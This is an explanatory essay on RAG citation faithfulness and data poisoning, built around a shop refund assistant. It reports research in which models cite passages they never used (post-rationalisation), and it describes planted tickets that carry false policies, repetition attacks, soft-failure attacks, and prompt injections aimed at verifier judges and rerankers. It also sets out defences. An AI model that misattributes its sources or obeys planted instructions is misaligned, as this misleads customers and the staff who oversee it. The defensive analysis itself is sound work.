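In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call a citation faithful only if the search retrieved the passage and the passage both supports the claim and had a causal effect on it. A model may instead answer from what it learned in training and then cite whichever passage seems to match, which they call *post-rationalisation*. The answer can look exactly like one with a faithful citation.

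To detect it, they gave Command-R+, a model Cohere trained to cite its sources, 1,444 real questions answerable from Wikipedia, with five passages for each. They took a cited phrase, typically about four tokens long, from an answer, added it to the end of another passage and asked the question again. For a question about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, they added the actor's name to a passage about a Richard Nixon speech. The new answer cited the Nixon passage alongside the real sources, although nothing in that passage connected the name to the role.

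| Passage that received the phrase | Answers that repeated the phrase | Answers that cited the altered passage for it |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's abstract puts the share of unfaithful citations at up to 57%. That figure is the share of altered passages that were cited in one version of the test, and it doesn't measure how many of Command-R+'s ordinary citations were unfaithful. It also excludes 226 answers that no longer contained the phrase, and including them would lower it to 39%.

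Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control in which they ran the same passages without the planted words. They measured

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

On questions from the same source, the model moved its citation to a relevant but previously uncited passage for 52 of 371 claims. It never did so in the control, so the effect was 14.0%. The effect was 14.8% and 9.1% on two other question sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on one based on web pages. The citation format may explain part of the gap from Command-R+'s 57%. Command-R+ cited about three passages for each phrase and could add another, while Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so their model had to drop the original. Khan and Bhuyan also tested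 three search agents that other researchers had built from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and none cited more faithfully than that model.

Both experiments are good evidence that a few matching words can attract a citation, but weaker evidence that the answers came from the model's memory, because the original passage was still there and may have produced the answer both times. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the planted words are in the altered passage, so a model that cites it might just be following an instruction to answer from the passages.

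### When faithfulness matters

A customer who wants to know when her refund will arrive needs only a genuine page that supports the answer. If the shop promises the money within five days on its help page, she can rely on that promise whether the model used the page or guessed correctly.

A correct citation may not show what led the assistant to its answer. If a shopper asks which kettle to buy, a planted review might lead the assistant to recommend a bad one, and the assistant might then cite the manufacturer's page for its capacity and price. Each cited fact would be correct, but the shopper couldn't tell from the citations that the review had influenced the choice. Similarly, if the shop's staff respond to a false answer by deleting only the cited passage, they may leave the one that caused the error.

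Staff can test whether a passage influenced a recommendation by removing it and asking the question again. If the recommendation changes, the passage probably influenced it. If it doesn't, the model may have used another passage with the same content, so the test can't rule out the removed one. Wallat and colleagues suggest letting a model cite its own memory, which would be more accurate than citing a page it didn't use. If an answer about refunds cites the model's memory, the shop should treat that as a reason to withhold it.

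### A false refund policy that passes

Suppose a stranger files a ticket written like a shop policy note, with a made-up rule that the shop refunds twice the price of any lost parcel. When a customer later asks about a lost parcel, the search returns the ticket, and the assistant repeats the rule and cites the ticket.

| Step of the check | What the software finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The ticket exists and the search returned it for this question | Pass |
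| Quotation | The quoted sentence matches the ticket word for word | Pass |
| Splitting | The answer makes one claim, that she will get back twice the price | Ready to judge |
| Support | The ticket contains a rule that entitles her to this | Pass |
| Action | The software has nothing to repair or remove | Answer sent |

Citation recall and precision are both 1. The attacker did have to write a general rule, because a record of one customer's double refund would fail in the same way as the voucher in the earlier example. The limit on `issue_refund` would still stop the assistant from refunding more than the price, but the customer would have a written promise from the shop with a source attached.

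Comparing the claim with every retrieved passage might expose the fraud, because the genuine help page offers only a full refund. But this works only if the search returned the help page, and even then the comparison doesn't show which of the two passages is correct.

Real evidence in the context doesn't reliably protect the model either. In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked fact-checking systems that retrieve evidence and must justify their verdicts. A few planted passages misled these systems even when credible evidence was present. The justifications repeated the error, so a user who read one to check the verdict would find the same falsehood in both.

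### Ranking sources by authority

The shop could label each passage with its source and let the model prefer the more authoritative one. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether models do this without being told to in *Whose Facts Win?*. They gave 13 open models two conflicting versions of a fact about an invented person, place or product, each attributed to an invented source. Eleven of the models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media users.

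Repetition reversed the models' preference for the government's version of the facts. All 13 models favoured a table from one social media account over the government's version when the account's table appeared twice. They still favoured the government when a single copy of the table named two accounts as its sources. The models therefore responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources. An instruction to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Combining such an instruction with special training reduced the effect of repetition on one small model by up to 79%.

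These were multiple-choice tests, and a model that reasons before answering might do better. But the shop shouldn't leave the ranking to the model when an attacker can plant the same false rule in several tickets. A passage's own text can't establish its authority either. *ShieldRAG* (2026) describes an attack called AuthChain, in which one planted document contains recent dates and fake endorsements from institutions.

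Ordinary code can enforce a stricter rule that only staff pages may support a claim about refunds. The code would label each document by how it entered the index and reject the double-refund claim no matter how many tickets repeated it. However, the assistant couldn't use a correct answer that appears only in a ticket. Staff would also have to keep the pages up to date, because an outdated page would override a colleague's accurate email. The rule doesn't protect against an attacker who can edit the staff pages.

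### Requiring sources to agree

A system can also look for agreement among the retrieved passages. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, do this in four steps:

1. The model answers the question separately from each passage. The software drops any passage that doesn't contain an answer.
2. An entailment model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other.
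3. The software finds the largest group of passages with no contradictions between them. If two groups are the same size, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked passages.
4. The model writes the final answer from that group alone.

Suppose the search returns the help page, two genuine tickets and two planted ones. The three genuine passages agree and contradict the planted pair, so the software keeps the genuine group. If the attacker replaces one genuine ticket with a third planted one, the planted passages outnumber the genuine ones three to two, and the software keeps the planted group. This happens even if the help page ranks first, because rank only breaks ties.

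The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini answered general questions correctly when given ten passages. In the last two columns, one of the ten passages contained an injection. RobustRAG is an older defence that votes on keywords from the separate answers.

| Method | No attack | Injection in the top passage | Injection in the tenth passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
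| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG loses almost no accuracy on these questions, but it uses much more computation. With ten relevant passages, it calls the main model 11 times instead of once and makes 45 comparisons between answers.

If the entailment model never made mistakes, the method would keep exactly the genuine passages as long as they were in the majority. Shen and colleagues prove a guarantee for an imperfect model only when the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages and the number of passages is large. The first step can make it easier for an attacker to obtain a majority than these limits suggest. If only three of ten passages discuss lost parcels, an attacker who wrote two of those three would have the majority.

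Other methods share this weakness. *RAGSentinel* (2026) looks for outliers in a model's internal representation of the passages, and *TriShieldRAG* (2026) combines several layers of defence, but both assume that poisoned passages are in the minority. Removing duplicates doesn't guarantee that they are. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) describes an attack with six passages that support the same false answer in different words. These passages look like independent evidence and get past filters that compare wording.

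Agreement between sources is more useful for public facts than for the shop's own rules. Several reviewers can independently report that a kettle leaks, but only the shop can decide its refund policy. Requiring two independent sources would reject the true policy if it appeared on only one page. An attacker with two email accounts could also supply two sources that appear independent for a false policy.

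### Showing the source and reporting conflicts

Showing customers the source and date of a cited document takes little work. A customer who sees that a promise of a double refund comes from "a customer ticket received last Tuesday" has more reason to doubt it than one who sees only a number in brackets. The software should show the date it received the document, since an attacker can write any date in the text. It also shouldn't treat the newest source as the best, because a planted ticket will often be newer than the policy page.

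This remedy leaves the final check to the customer, who may never open the source. If she does open the ticket, she will find the rule there as the assistant described it. Several planted tickets could make the answer look better supported. The shop also can't show her the full text of other customers' genuine tickets without revealing private details, so she may have only a label to judge by.

The assistant could instead report that its sources disagree, but models often don't do this without help. When Schuster and colleagues added an option to say that a question couldn't be answered, nine of the 13 models gave that option an average probability below 13%, even though the sources conflicted. The shop would need separate software to detect conflicts and make the assistant report them.

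If the assistant reports every conflict, an attacker no longer has to make it believe a false policy, since one contradictory ticket is enough to cast doubt on the real one. Several tickets could make a settled rule look widely disputed. The shop can limit this by telling customers only about conflicts between staff pages and sending the others to staff.

### Answers that say nothing

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, studied attacks that exploit this kind of doubt. They call the result a *soft failure*, a fluent answer that discusses the subject but doesn't resolve the question. In one example, a planted document used a made-up organisation's report of conflicting records to cast doubt on where a film is set. The assistant listed the right town as one of several possibilities and advised the user to consult more sources.

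For each question, the researchers planted one document and revised it using another model's ratings of how useful the resulting answer was. They used only questions that the system answered properly without an attack. With a small Llama 2 model, soft failures occurred on 80–98% of questions, depending on the dataset. Documents prepared against that model also caused soft failures in 67% of cases with GPT-4.1 mini, 71% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. These models are now old, so the rates may be lower for current ones.

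The table shows the share of questions that ended in soft failure with each defence. In Chain-of-Verification, the model rechecks and revises its answer.

| Questions | No defence | Citation check | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 90.9% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Financial | 95.2% | 93.4% | 77.3% |
| Requiring several steps | 82.0% | 81.6% | 57.1% |

The citation check barely helped because a vague answer can be fully supported by its sources. A planted document that describes conflicting records supports a claim that the records conflict. A third defence, Self-RAG, lowered soft failures to 60–68%, but explicit refusals rose to 24–25% on two of the three datasets. A refusal, like an empty answer, doesn't tell a customer when her refund will arrive.

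These failures are also easy to miss in tests. In the benchmark with six differently worded passages, 47–66% of outputs under attack were abstentions or some other answer, which don't show up in a count of correct answers and successful attacks. For common questions, the shop could list the facts a useful answer must contain, such as the amount and date of a refund, and check for them. It could also watch for a sudden rise in vague answers or refusals about one subject, which may be the first sign of a planted document.

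### Injecting the verifier

The model that checks whether a cited passage supports a claim has to read that passage, so an attacker can write instructions for that model as well as for the assistant. A planted ticket might tell any model reviewing it to mark the claim as supported. If the checking model followed that instruction, the assistant could promise a voucher that the ticket never mentioned, and the citation would still pass.

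*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews tests of four kinds of attack on models that judge text. On average, the attacks succeeded 50–68% of the time against open models and 27–44% against stronger ones such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In another study in the review, changing only the judge's prompt template could alter its resistance by up to 40 percentage points. These rates may not apply to the shop's check, because the models are old and deciding whether one passage supports one claim is a narrower task than many judges perform.

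A second judge may help less than expected. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing the verdicts of several models to catch some attacks, but also reports that attacks transferred between open models 51–63% of the time. If an attack that fooled the first judge had a 60% chance of fooling the second, requiring both to approve a claim would stop only 40% of such attacks.

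Rerankers are exposed for the same reason. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) added instructions to passages that a model had not picked as the most relevant. When GPT-4.1 mini had to choose between two passages, it switched to the altered one at least 98% of the time. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they follow instructions better.

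Flan-T5, an older family of models with a different architecture, chose the altered passage only about 3% of the time. In a separate test, the researchers put injections into every irrelevant passage and scored the resulting rankings from 0 to 1. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 0.73 to between 0.07 and 0.30, while the three-billion-parameter Flan-T5 stayed at about 0.7. One planted ticket would do much less damage. Still, the shop could use the smaller model and lose little ranking quality when there is no attack.

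A dedicated entailment model may be a safer verifier for similar reasons, because it only classifies pairs of texts and doesn't carry out instructions. An attacker can still try to confuse it. The entailment model in ReliabilityRAG was about 91% accurate on ordinary pairs but only 70% accurate on a set designed to be difficult. Whichever model the shop uses, the verifier should have no tools and should return only labels from a fixed set, so that a successful injection can only change a verdict.

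### What the check catches during an injection

The citation check is most useful when an injection makes the assistant add something its cited sources don't support. Suppose a planted email contains an instruction to end the reply with a link for "confirming" the customer's bank details. If the assistant cites the help page on refunds for this step, the judge will flag the claim because the page has no such link. If the assistant cites nothing, the claim has a citation recall of 0. An invented statement that the shop has frozen the customer's account would fail in the same way.

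The repair step can undo this protection if the planted email is the best match for the unsupported claim. The software would then attach the attacker's text as evidence for the attacker's link. For links, payments and account security, the shop should therefore allow repairs only from staff pages.

The check also runs too late to stop some attacks, because it examines the final answer. In the lost-parcel attack, the answer to the customer is correct and cites the right help page, so it passes every step of the check, but the email with her details has already been sent.
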